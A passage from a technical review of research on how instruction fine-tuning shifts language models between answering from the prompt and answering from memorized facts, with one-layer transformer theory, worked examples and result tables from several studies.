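The same rise and fall appeared in six combinations of model and dataset. It also appeared when all the weights were trained instead of a small set of added ones, and when the prompt included an instruction to answer only from the context.

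Reliance on the prompt often peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data, while the average score on four standard benchmarks kept rising, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain the decline. One of those benchmarks, SQuAD, consists of questions about passages that agree with the facts. A model can therefore improve on SQuAD while becoming less likely to follow a passage that contradicts what is stored in its weights.

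### Which training examples cause the decline

Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause by removing different kinds of examples from the training data, mostly with Llama2-7B and Alpaca.

They first considered whether the model was memorizing more facts that contradicted the test prompts. About 5% of Alpaca's examples mention countries or their capitals. After removing these, they tested the model on passages that gave countries false capitals. Reliance on the prompt still rose and fell, so the change extends to facts that the fine-tuning data don't cover.

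Next, they kept only the roughly 30% of Alpaca examples that come with an input passage. This removed the questions that the model can only answer from memory, but reliance on the prompt still declined. It declined even when they trained on SQuAD, where the passage always contains the answer word for word.

However, a prompt can include a passage that the model doesn't need. For the question "Lionel Messi plays for which country?", an overview of Messi's career only repeats what is already stored in a pretrained model's weights. We call such examples redundant here (Goyal and colleagues call them "non-context-critical"). In a context-critical example, such as ranking players by a table of scores, the model can't answer without the passage.

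In some examples, the prompt becomes redundant partway through the answer. If the instruction is to list the top five scorers from a given country, the model needs the prompt to identify the country. But during training it is given the correct beginning of each answer, so after the first player's name it can guess the country and recall the rest.

To separate the two groups, Goyal and colleagues measured how well the model predicted each answer without the passage and removed the most predictable quarter of the examples. After filtering, reliance on the prompt barely declined with Alpaca and didn't decline with SQuAD.

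This is the paper's best evidence that redundant examples cause the decline. It would be stronger with a control run that removed a random quarter of the data, because the filter also changes the mix of tasks and removes easy answers. Models trained on the filtered Alpaca data also scored lower on the standard benchmarks than models trained on the full dataset.

### The one-layer model after pretraining

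The theory explains how redundant examples could have this effect, and why they wouldn't have it at once. The model has one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. Each prompt consists of a context word $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The right answer is always the context word. In the notation of the background section, the logits are

$$\xi=a_c\,W_UW_Vx_c+a_s\,W_UW_Vx_s+a_r\,W_UW_Vx_r ,$$

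where $W_U$ is fixed.

Without a feed-forward layer, the value matrix both copies "Bangkok" from the context word and stores the association from "Thailand" to "Bangkok" learned in pretraining. Copying and recall use the same attention weights, which add up to one, so the model can rely more on the context word only by relying less on the subject.

Two probabilities describe the state that pretraining leaves. If all the attention went to the context word, the right answer would get probability $\delta_C$. If it all went to the subject of a memorized fact, the right answer would get $\delta_M$. Goyal and colleagues assume that

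$$\delta_C>\frac{3}{K_A-1},\qquad \delta_M>2\delta_C,$$

where $K_A$ is the number of possible answers. Copying works better than guessing, but recall is at least twice as reliable. In a context-critical example, the subject is unfamiliar and makes all the answers equally likely.

The remaining assumptions simplify the calculation. All context words share one direction in embedding space, $\theta_C$, and all subjects share a perpendicular one, $\theta_S$. Attention starts evenly divided between the context word and the subject. Each subject has its own answer and appears only once in the fine-tuning data. All examples within a group behave alike.

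### What each group does to attention

Because the value matrix already works, the key-query matrix has a gradient from the first step, unlike in a model that starts from zero. Let $h_c$ be the amount by which the context word raises the right answer's logit above those of the other answers, and $h_s$ the corresponding amount for the subject. If the relation word receives no attention, one example pushes the context word's attention score up by

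$$a_c\,a_s\,(1-p)\,(h_c-h_s),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model currently gives the right answer. The factor $1-p$ is the model's remaining error. The last factor determines the direction of the push.

In a context-critical example, $h_s$ is zero, so the push is always towards the context word. In a redundant example, the push is towards the subject because the subject is the better predictor. At the start of fine-tuning, the model already answers the redundant examples well from memory, so their error is small and their push is weak. The context-critical examples have a large error, so their push dominates.

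As attention moves to the context word, the model gets better at the context-critical examples, so they push attention towards the context less strongly. The model also gets worse at the redundant examples, because it had used the subject to answer them and now attends to it less. The redundant examples therefore push attention towards the subject more strongly.

Proposition 1 turns this into a statement about two gradient steps. It freezes the value matrix, trains only the key-query matrix, and requires at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones. Let $G_C=x_r^\top(-\nabla_{W_{KQ}}L)\,\theta_C$ measure the push towards context words in general, and let $G_S$ be the same expression with $\theta_S$. Then for some learning rate,

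$$G_C>0>G_S\ \text{ before the first step},\qquad G_C<0<G_S\ \text{ after it}.$$

Theorem 1 applies this to a prompt that contradicts a memorized fact. Let $M^{(t)}$ be the probability of the prompt's answer after $t$ steps, counting only that answer and the memorized one. Under the conditions of Proposition 1, and if the prompt's answer doesn't occur in the fine-tuning data,

$$M^{(1)}>M^{(0)}\quad\text{and}\quad M^{(1)}>M^{(2)}.$$

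Because of the shared directions, training on any subject changes attention to all subjects, including ones that never appear during fine-tuning. The effect therefore extends to new facts, consistent with the experiment in which Goyal and colleagues removed countries and capitals from Alpaca.

Two further propositions cover the other parts of the problem:

- **Proposition 2** concerns questions without a passage, such as "Thailand, capital". Adding one whose answer the model has memorized increases $G_S$ at the first step and leaves $G_C$ unchanged. Pure recall examples therefore make the shift towards the subject stronger, though the filtering experiments show that the decline also occurs without them.
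- **Proposition 3** concerns the value matrix. One gradient step on it makes the subject of a context-critical example a better predictor of the answer. With enough training, the model memorizes the answer and the example becomes redundant.

### An example in which only the mixture changes

Suppose there are 100 possible answers, $h_c$ is 4 in every example, and $h_s$ is 10 for memorized subjects. Then $\delta_C$ is 0.36 and $\delta_M$ is 0.996, which satisfies the assumptions. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the same number describe how attention is split between the context word and the subject in every prompt.

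When attention is evenly divided, the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.07 in a context-critical example and 0.92 in a redundant one. Ignoring the common factor $a_ca_s$, the context-critical example pushes attention towards the context word with a strength of 3.72, and the redundant example pushes it towards the subject with a strength of 0.50. When 89% of the attention is on the context word, the probabilities are 0.26 and 0.51, and both pushes have a strength of about 2.95.

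An equal mixture of the two groups is therefore in balance at 89%. Other mixtures have different balance points:

| Share of context-critical examples | First push | Final attention to the context word | Probability of the prompt's answer in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.67 towards context | approaches 100% | approaches 0.98 |
| 50% | 1.61 towards context | 89% | 0.93 |
| 25% | 0.56 towards context | 66% | 0.33 |
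| 10% | 0.07 towards subject | 47% | 0.03 |

Before fine-tuning, the probability in the last column is 0.05. When only a quarter of the examples need the prompt, attention still moves towards the context word, but not far enough for the model to prefer the prompt's answer in a conflict. With a tenth, it moves the wrong way from the start. (Proposition 1 covers only the first two rows.)

The example also exposes a weakness in the theory. With small gradient steps, attention would rise to its balance point and stay there, because in a model with only one adjustable number, attention can't fall again unless a step overshoots that point. Goyal and colleagues' key-query matrix can also adjust attention to individual words, which allows more complicated paths, but Proposition 1 guarantees only that some learning rate produces the reversal. It doesn't show that an ordinary learning rate would produce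 the slow decline in the experiments.

By Proposition 3, memorization could also reduce reliance on the prompt. If the model memorized half of the context-critical answers in an equal mixture, the share of context-critical examples would fall to 25% and the probability of the prompt's answer would fall from 0.93 to 0.33. But this can't easily explain a decline that begins during the first pass through the data, when every example is still new. Memorizing earlier examples doesn't make later ones redundant unless the same facts recur.

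The theory also depends on recall being more reliable than copying. If the two were equally reliable, $h_c-h_s$ would be zero in a redundant example, so the example would have no effect on attention. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found something similar in training from scratch, where ICL lasted once copying was as accurate as recall. In a real passage, the model has to pick the answer out of many words, so memory could help even when the passage contains the answer, as it does in SQuAD.

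Goyal and colleagues also measured Llama2-7B's attention to the passage, averaged over all layers, during fine-tuning on Alpaca. This average rose and then fell, as the theory predicts. They make no causal claim from this result, because information from the passage spreads to other positions in a deep network, and attention to those positions may carry it too.

### How well the remedies worked

Filtering out redundant examples worked best, but it requires a dataset that stores the passage separately from the question, and many datasets don't. Goyal and colleagues therefore tried two other remedies that follow from the theory.

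One way to increase reliance on the prompt is to add examples whose passage contradicts a memorized fact, such as "Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital" with the answer "Chiang Mai". Attending to the subject gives the wrong answer in these examples, so training on them pushes attention strongly towards the context word. In the example above, with 25% context-critical data, adding one of these for every ten other examples would raise the probability of the prompt's answer from 0.33 to about 0.61.

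Goyal and colleagues expanded Alpaca by 10% with questions that had swapped names. Reliance on the prompt increased notably on the biographies, which are similar to the added data, but not on the quotes. Accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%, perhaps because training on the added data discourages answers that agree with known facts. In TULU, where the added questions made up only 1% of the data, they had little effect on the decline in reliance on the prompt or on SQuAD accuracy.

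The lack of improvement on the quotes is evidence against the assumption of shared directions. If one direction represented every kind of context, training on swapped names should also help the model follow an instruction to change a saying. The shift towards memory seems to generalize across facts, while this correction generalizes only to similar tasks. Despite that limit, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) draws on the same explanation and adds questions with counterfactual passages to the training of a model that answers from retrieved documents.

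The other remedy is to train only the key and query matrices, so that the value matrices can't store new facts. This improved reliance on the prompt for the world facts but not for the biographies or quotes, and it can lower scores on standard benchmarks. If new facts in the value matrices were the main cause of the decline, the improvement should have extended to the biographies and quotes. But large models also store facts in their feed-forward layers, which the one-layer model lacks, and freezing those as well may limit how much a model can learn from fine-tuning.

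### A rival explanation: the chat format

*On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) studies the simpler ability to find a given sentence in a long, irrelevant text. It compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of eight open models. Most of the models made more errors after fine-tuning, even though the test doesn't involve a conflict with stored facts.

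The errors depended on the chat template, the markers that separate the user's text from the assistant's. When Wang and colleagues removed the markers, the fine-tuned models did much better, sometimes better than the pretrained versions. Llama-2-13B-Chat recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it. Fine-tuning had therefore not destroyed the models' ability to retrieve information from the prompt.

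Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to a bias about roles, in which the model learns to give less weight to text marked as the user's. In all the models they examined, applying the template moved attention from the user's text to the assistant's. When they reduced the attention to everything except the user's text, the recall of Llama-2-13B-Chat rose to 93.8%, recovering a little under half of the recall lost with the template. The change slightly lowered performance on DROP, a reading test that also requires arithmetic. Attention seems to be part of the cause, but Wang and colleagues don't think it explains the whole bias.

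Like Goyal and colleagues, they start from training examples that the model can answer without much help from the user's text. They think the model learns the bias from these examples. To find the examples that do depend on the user's text, they measured how much attention a small fine-tuned model gave to that text while producing each response. At the threshold they chose, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM depended on it.

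They added a special token to those instructions during fine-tuning and then to every test prompt. For Llama-2-7B trained on ShareGPT, recall in the sentence-finding test rose from 34% to 70%, and accuracy on SQuAD rose from 76.8% to 79.1%. Its rating for general conversation fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10, though the rating rose with WizardLM. With the token, the model may also learn other features that the selected instructions share, especially when few instructions are selected.

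These results support what the one-layer account says about the data and the idea that attention moves away from the prompt. They don't test whether reliance on the prompt first rises, because Wang and colleagues compared the models only before and after fine-tuning. The results also suggest that the shift is tied to a format, whereas Goyal and colleagues describe a general tendency to answer from memory.

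The one-layer model can account for this difference. Its key-query matrix learns how much attention to give each word when the last word is the relation $r$. If the prompt ended in a word whose embedding is perpendicular to that of $r$, fine-tuning's change to the matrix would not affect attention. In a chat prompt, the marker that opens the assistant's turn could play the role of $r$, so removing it could restore the earlier attention. Goyal and colleagues always tested their fine-tuned models with the matching template, so their results don't show how much of the decline would disappear without one.

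### Training with and without a supporting passage

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, varied the data more directly. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on about 29,000 examples, either with relevant passages or without them. When the test prompts contained a passage, the models trained with passages scored 5.5 percentage points higher on average over 11 question-answering datasets. On a set of questions whose passages contradict known facts, the gains were larger:

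| Model | Trained without passages | Trained with passages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Attention changed in the same direction. After training with passages, the model attended most to the passage for 60.6% of the words it generated, compared with 23.6% after training without them. But the models trained with passages did worse when the test prompts contained no passage.

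Lee and colleagues suspected that models store less in their weights when the passage supplies the answer. To test this, they also trained models on false facts. Models that saw those facts without a passage memorized them more strongly, and forgot more of their prior knowledge, than models that saw them with one. This is consistent with the one-layer account, in which the value matrix learns in proportion to the remaining error, which is smaller when the model can copy the answer. Proposition 2 also fits the broader result, since training on questions without passages should move attention towards the subject.

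They also found that training with passages led to better use of passages than training without them, even when the passages were redundant because they agreed with facts already stored in the model's weights. This need not conflict with Goyal and colleagues' findings, because it compares two finished models, while Goyal and colleagues compared successive stages of the same run. Training on redundant examples could lead to better use of passages than training on examples with no passage, and still reduce the model's reliance on the prompt from an earlier peak.

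Lee and colleagues reconcile the results differently, suggesting that the earlier studies of lost context awareness trained without external knowledge. That doesn't explain all of Goyal and colleagues' results, because reliance on the prompt also declined when they trained only on SQuAD or on the part of Alpaca with input passages. The placement of the passages may matter more. During training, Lee and colleagues put each passage directly before the sentence of the response that it supported, so the model may not have learned to treat the passage as the user's text.

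They also trained single models on mixtures in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples had a passage, keeping the total number of examples fixed. A larger share with passages generally improved answers to prompts with a passage and slightly worsened answers to prompts without one. An equal mixture gave the best balance. The trend agrees in direction with the one-layer theory, but they varied how many examples had a passage, not how many needed one.

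Using two separate models worked slightly better than training one model on any mixture. Lee and colleagues sent prompts with a passage to a model trained with passages, and all other prompts to a model trained without passages. The average score was 56.7, compared with 55.6 for a single model trained on mixed data.

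## Facts first, reading the prompt second: what a second training stage adds

Fine-tuning made the models of Goyal and colleagues rely less on their prompts, but it can also teach a model to use its prompt in a new way. For example, the correct completion of "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," is "Greece", which the model can't copy because it isn't in the prompt. The weights may store this answer along with the Parthenon's age and architectural style, but the word "Parthenon" alone doesn't determine which fact to give. The model has to infer from the first two pairs that the answer should be a country.

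*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) calls this ability contextual recall. It combines ICL and IWL because the model infers the kind of fact from the prompt and recalls the fact itself from its weights.

### Stored facts that the model can't reach

The experiment used 256 subjects, each with one attribute for each of eight types, such as country or year built. Each pretraining sequence mentioned one subject five times. Each mention was followed by 80 filler words and then one of the subject's attributes. The filler words had different statistics for each attribute type, much as a sentence about a building's location differs from one about its age.

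A two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer learned these facts well. It first learned which type of attribute comes next, and then which attribute. But its accuracy stayed near zero on prompts like the one about the Parthenon, because it had learned to identify the type from the filler words, which these prompts lack.

Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on prompts with 16 example pairs, using only 128 of the subjects. Afterwards it could also answer prompts about the other 128, whose facts it had seen only in pretraining. Since it couldn't have learned those facts during fine-tuning, it must have learned a new way to retrieve them.

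In another version, the fine-tuning prompts had one to five filler words between each subject and its attribute, while the test prompts still had none. These filler words were too few to identify the type reliably, so the model had to infer it from the examples. The model improved first on the fine-tuning format and later on the test format. It needed about as many fine-tuning subjects as the model trained directly on the test format did.

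The researchers also found that, after fine-tuning, the model represents the type in the output of the second attention layer. This output was similar for prompts that asked for the same type, and the similarity increased with the number of examples. Replacing this output with the average for another type shifted the model's answer towards that type. The shift was easier to produce when the filler statistics had differed more between types in pretraining.

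### Two attention heads, before and after fine-tuning

For the mathematical analysis, Vasudeva and colleagues use one attention layer without a feed-forward layer. A relation word that names the type, such as "country", now replaces one of the filler words. A separator, written here as a colon, comes before each attribute.

They construct weights that answer every pretraining question correctly. Two heads produce the attribute, and a third handles the other words. The relation head attends to the latest relation word and raises the score of every attribute of that type. The subject head attends to the subject and lowers the score of every attribute that the subject doesn't have. Their value matrices are

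$$W_V^{\text{rel}}=\sum_{\ell}\Big(\sum_{u\in U_\ell}e_u\Big)e_{r_\ell}^\top,\qquad W_V^{\text{subj}}=-\sum_j\Big(\sum_{u\notin A_j}e_u\Big)e_{s_j}^\top,$$

where $e_v$ is the vector for word $v$, $U_\ell$ contains the attributes of type $\ell$, $r_\ell$ is the relation word for that type, and $A_j$ contains the attributes of subject $s_j$. For a question about the Parthenon's country, the scores are:

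| Possible answer | Relation head | Subject head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Italy | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Doric (the Parthenon's style) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gothic | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The same weights fail on "Niagara Falls : Canada Colosseum : Italy Parthenon :". This prompt has no relation word, so the relation head contributes nothing. The subject head attends equally to all three subjects and averages their outputs. If the subjects have no attributes in common, each of their attributes scores $-2/3$ and every other attribute scores $-1$. Words that aren't attributes score 0, the highest score, so the model answers with one of them.

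Two changes are enough to fix this. The subject head has to attend only to the last subject. The relation head has to attend to the attributes in the prompt, and its value matrix has to link each attribute to all the others of its type:

$$W_V^{\text{rel}}\;\to\;W_V^{\text{rel}}+c\sum_\ell\Big(\sum_{u\in U_\ell}e_u\Big)\Big(\sum_{u\in U_\ell}e_u\Big)^\top.$$

"Canada" and "Italy" now have the same effect that the word "country" had before. The subject head's value matrix, which contains the facts about each subject, does not change.

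### Which weights move first

Theorem 1 shows that gradient descent can find these changes within two steps, starting from the constructed weights of the relation and subject heads. It assumes unlimited data and keeps the subject head's value matrix fixed. Every attribute must belong to at least one fine-tuning subject, and the fine-tuning subjects must greatly outnumber the attributes of any one type. The theorem also multiplies the key-query weights by a very large number, so that a position that scores even slightly higher than the others receives all the attention.

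One gradient step changes the attention score of position $t$ in proportion to

$$a_t\,(b_t-\bar b),$$

where $a_t$ is the position's current attention weight, $b_t$ measures how much its output favours the right answer, and $\bar b$ is the attention-weighted average of $b_t$ over the prompt.

The subject head can use this signal immediately because pretraining has already given it a working value matrix. When the answer is "Greece", the head's outputs for Niagara Falls and the Colosseum lower the right answer's score, but its output for the Parthenon doesn't, so attention moves towards the Parthenon, the last subject. Any subject can come last, so the effects on individual names cancel on average over all prompts, leaving a higher attention score for the position just before the final separator.

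The relation head's key-query matrix has no gradient at first because its value matrix responds only to relation words, which makes $b_t$ zero at every position in these prompts. But the value matrix can change immediately. Attention is uniform, so the first step associates the answer with everything in the prompt, including "Canada" and "Italy". Over many prompts, each attribute becomes linked to all the attributes of its type.

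These links give the key-query matrix a gradient at the second step, which moves attention from the subjects towards the attributes. The value matrix in the relation head therefore learns before attention does, as in the models trained from scratch.

### How much the theorem guarantees

The first step also links the separator to every attribute, because every answer follows a separator. With the values used in the one-layer experiments (five examples per prompt and eight types with 32 attributes each), the formulas make this link about 38 times as strong as a link between two attributes. Vasudeva and colleagues remove the separator link with a projection. Otherwise, by the same calculation, the second step would move attention mainly towards the separators, which contain no information about the type.

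In the second step, position matters more than the words. Apart from a common factor, being an attribute adds $2/(3\cdot8\cdot32)$, or about 0.003, to a word's attention score, while being in one of the five usual attribute positions adds $1/5$. The relation head therefore finds the attributes mainly by their distance from the end of the prompt, a positional shortcut of the kind Kawata and colleagues studied. The guarantee covers test prompts with the same spacing as the fine-tuning prompts. In the two-layer experiment, Vasudeva and colleagues varied the number of filler words to prevent the model from relying on a fixed distance.

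The theorem guarantees perfect accuracy, but accuracy requires only that the right answer has the highest score. With these values and a learning rate of 1 for the relation head's value matrix, "Greece" would score about 0.00004 higher than the next-best answer. A confident answer would require a far larger learning rate or many more steps.

The theorem assumes that the stored facts survive, since it keeps the subject head's value matrix fixed. Experiments support this assumption. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer model without this restriction, the subject head's value matrix barely changed during fine-tuning, while the relation head's changed a lot. The trained heads mostly attended as in the construction, although other random seeds could lead to a different mechanism, in which the subject head raises the scores of the subject's own attributes instead of lowering the scores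 of the rest.

### How much the second stage has to cover

Fine-tuning on half the subjects can help the other half because the useful changes aren't specific to particular subjects. They are specific to attributes, though, so if no fine-tuning subject is in Greece, the relation head never learns to link "Greece" with "Italy" and "Canada".

If each attribute belongs to eight of the 256 subjects, a random half of the subjects covers over 99% of the attributes, while a random 32 cover only about two thirds. In the one-layer experiments with 32 or 64 fine-tuning subjects, accuracy on the remaining subjects rose with the number of different attributes among the fine-tuning subjects.

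Covering the attributes isn't always enough. With the same number of fine-tuning subjects, a one-layer model pretrained on 2,048 subjects did worse on subjects not used in fine-tuning than a model pretrained on 256. Both models recalled their facts perfectly after pretraining, but the heads of the model pretrained on 2,048 subjects resembled the construction much less. So models that recall their facts equally well can differ in how easily fine-tuning extends to facts it doesn't revisit.

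*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) proves a similar coverage condition for a model with a feed-forward layer. The pretraining sentences state facts in different phrasings, such as "was born in" and "comes from". Fine-tuning then uses a question format that omits these phrases, so the model must answer from the subject and a format word. The prompt contains no examples, and the answer comes entirely from the weights.

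In this model, the feed-forward layer stores each fact together with the phrasings that expressed it. Fine-tuning makes the format word activate the same features as those phrasings. The model can then recall facts that never appeared in fine-tuning, if fine-tuning covered enough of the phrasings in use.

For example, suppose there are 100 phrasings and pretraining states each common fact in five of them, chosen at random. Fine-tuning on 20 of these facts would cover about 64% of the phrasings, and fine-tuning on 100 would cover about 99%. When the number of fine-tuning facts times the number of phrasings per fact is no larger than the total number of phrasings, as with 20 facts, the theory allows for stored facts that the model still cannot retrieve after fine-tuning. Xu and Chen suggest that this is one source of hallucination. Their experiments with GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B followed the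 predicted trends.

### When the order of the stages matters

In both of these theories, the model learns the facts first and a general way to reach them second. *Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) studies a task in which the model has to learn the general relation first. The data change between its two stages, unlike in *Disentangling Feature Structure* (2025), where "two-stage" means a model learns simple features before complex ones.

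Each example contains only an item and a relation, so all the knowledge has to come from the weights. Training includes three kinds of facts:

- A chair is used for resting.
- A sofa is used for resting.
- A sofa is furniture.

The model is a single attention layer followed by a linear layer that produces the answer. The first two facts show that a chair is similar to another item, and the third is that the other item is furniture. The test is whether the model concludes that a chair is furniture, although no training example includes this fact.

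Xu, Yan and Zhang prove that the model draws the conclusion if it learns all three facts together, provided the facts about resting appear often enough. It also succeeds if it learns both facts about resting before the one about furniture. But if it first learns that a chair is for resting and a sofa is furniture, and then that a sofa is for resting, it fits all the training data and still fails the test. Its error is $1-1/N$ for $N$ pairs of items, which is no better than guessing.

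The reason is that when "chair" and "sofa" have to produce the same answer early in training, the gradient moves their vectors in the value matrix in the same direction until they nearly coincide. The linear layer then attaches "furniture" to a vector that both items share. In the unsuccessful order, the two items have different answers during the first stage, so their vectors stay nearly perpendicular. "Furniture" becomes attached to the sofa's vector alone, and learning later that a sofa is for resting doesn't change that.

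The proof makes this failure somewhat too easy, because it freezes the attention layer in the second stage. The two vectors couldn't become similar then even if the gradient favoured it. However, the failure also appeared when Xu and colleagues trained all the weights of a one-layer model throughout. The similarity between the vectors reached 0.44 in the unsuccessful order, against 0.71 in the successful one, but the model still almost never drew the conclusion. Larger models showed the same pattern in a weaker form:

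| Model | All facts together | Similarity first | Similarity completed last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, all weights trained | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, trained on artificial data | 100% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3-1B, fine-tuned | 73% | 86% | 53% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 85% | 72% | 33% |
| Qwen-3-8B, fine-tuned | 84% | 75% | 34% |

The last three models had already been trained on plenty of text about chairs and sofas, which may explain why they still did better than chance with the unsuccessful order. Learning similarity first was also better than learning everything together for some of these models but not others.

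The same mechanism determines whether the small model can chain two facts, going from A to B and then from B to C. To do this, the model must represent A and B similarly. Training on the two links alone doesn't produce similar representations, but adding examples that map B to itself does, because A and B then have the same answer. GPT-2 solved 99.7% of these problems with the added examples and none without them.

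Contextual recall works when the model learns the facts first because the second stage doesn't have to change how the model stores them. The subject head already holds the facts, and fine-tuning adds the links between attributes in a different head. In the furniture task, by contrast, the new conclusion depends on where the model stores the fact. If it stores "furniture" in a vector used only for the sofa, learning about similarity afterward doesn't lead it to the new conclusion.

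### Learning to use the prompt first

*Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyses the reverse schedule, ICL first, then IWL. The model has one attention layer without a softmax. In pretraining, it learns to estimate a linear function $y=\theta^\top x$ from examples in the prompt, with a new $\theta$ each time. In fine-tuning, it learns one particular function, $\theta_0$, from prompts without examples.

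Without examples, the model's prediction has the form

$$\hat y=(v^\top x)\,(q+x^\top Qx),$$

where $v$ comes from the value matrix and $q$ and $Q$ from the key-query matrix. To equal $\theta_0^\top x$ for every input, the second bracket has to be constant, so $x^\top Qx$ must vanish. But $Q$ is the part that compares the query with the examples. When fine-tuning can change all the weights, the best solution removes $Q$ and stores $\theta_0$ in $v$. Given examples again, this model averages over everything in the prompt instead of focusing on the query, and its prediction approaches zero as the number of examples grows.

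If fine-tuning changes only the value matrix, $Q$ stays the same and the model can store $\theta_0$ only approximately. The table gives the theoretical errors for inputs with five components. An error of 100% means the model does no better than always answering zero, and 0% means its only error comes from noise in the labels.

| Training | $\theta_0$, no examples | $\theta_0$, many examples | $-\theta_0$, many examples |
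|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning the value matrix | 22% | 1% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning the value matrix, with examples in some prompts | 22% | 0% | 5% |

The 22% penalty for the compromise is $2/(d+4)$, so it shrinks as the input dimension $d$ grows. Including prompts with examples in fine-tuning improves the model on the function used for fine-tuning but makes it slightly worse on others.

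This suggests freezing the key and query matrices and training the rest, whereas one of the remedies Goyal and colleagues tried was to train only those two matrices. Even in their own one-layer theory, freezing the key-query matrix should protect the model's use of the prompt.

Lee and colleagues calculate which weights minimize the loss. They don't calculate how gradient descent reaches those weights, but the errors of the small models they trained matched their predictions. They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to answer humanities questions without examples in the prompt. Training all the weights improved accuracy on prompts without examples but lowered it on prompts with seven. Training only the value matrices brought a similar improvement and preserved accuracy on the seven-example prompts.

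### Using the prompt to fill the weights

A model that can already use its prompt may also learn new facts faster. *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025) tests this with an artificial translation task. A text passes through five translations in a row, each with its own phrasebook that replaces pairs of letters with other pairs. Each letter of the final text depends on ten letters of the original, so the phrasebooks are very hard to work out from finished translations.

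Llama 3.2-3B first learned to translate using phrasebooks given in the prompt, which were random and new each time so that it couldn't memorize them. It was then trained on one fixed set of phrasebooks while the rules were gradually removed from the prompt. By the end, the model could translate without any phrasebook, and it had needed about a tenth as many examples as ordinary fine-tuning. The method failed with a model that hadn't first learned to use phrasebooks, and also when the prompt always contained every rule the model needed.

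The second failure fits the earlier finding that models store less when a passage supplies the answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the model stored a rule only if removing it from the prompt raised the loss.

Zhu and colleagues' theory uses a simplified model in which each layer performs one translation and takes each rule from the prompt or from its weights. Without phrasebooks in the prompt, the number of training examples needed grows at least exponentially with the number of translations, $d$. With them, a search procedure that removes one rule at a time needs a number that grows only like $d\log d$, for a fixed alphabet. When only one rule is missing, the model's error almost directly identifies it, but the gradient identifies each missing rule less reliably when there are many. They prove a result for gradient descent itself only for two translations, although simulations with ten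 also learned quickly.

### Changing the mixture gradually

A schedule can also change the proportions of the data without dividing training into separate stages. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string. Four examples in the prompt showed which one to copy. The models trained repeatedly on the same 20,000 sequences, so they could also memorize the answers.

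When the two tasks made up equal shares of the data throughout training, only 22 of 100 models learned to answer new prompts reliably, and most of the others lowered their training loss by memorizing. When one task started at 90% of the data and its share fell steadily to 50%, all 100 models learned to use the examples.

The gradual schedule also made the circuits for the two tasks more separate. Disabling the second attention layer reduced accuracy on copying the first symbol to 2%, but accuracy on copying the last symbol stayed at 99%. In the successful models trained on equal proportions, disabling that layer damaged both abilities. When Bruijns and colleagues later fine-tuned the models to refuse one of the tasks, those trained on the gradual schedule were less likely to start refusing the other too.

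No theorem yet explains this result, and both of its tasks need the prompt. Vasudeva and colleagues leave open whether contextual recall would develop as well if pretraining and fine-tuning data were mixed from the start. The gradient formulas give one reason to expect a difference, because in a mixed run the subject head's attention couldn't improve until the model had learned some of the facts.
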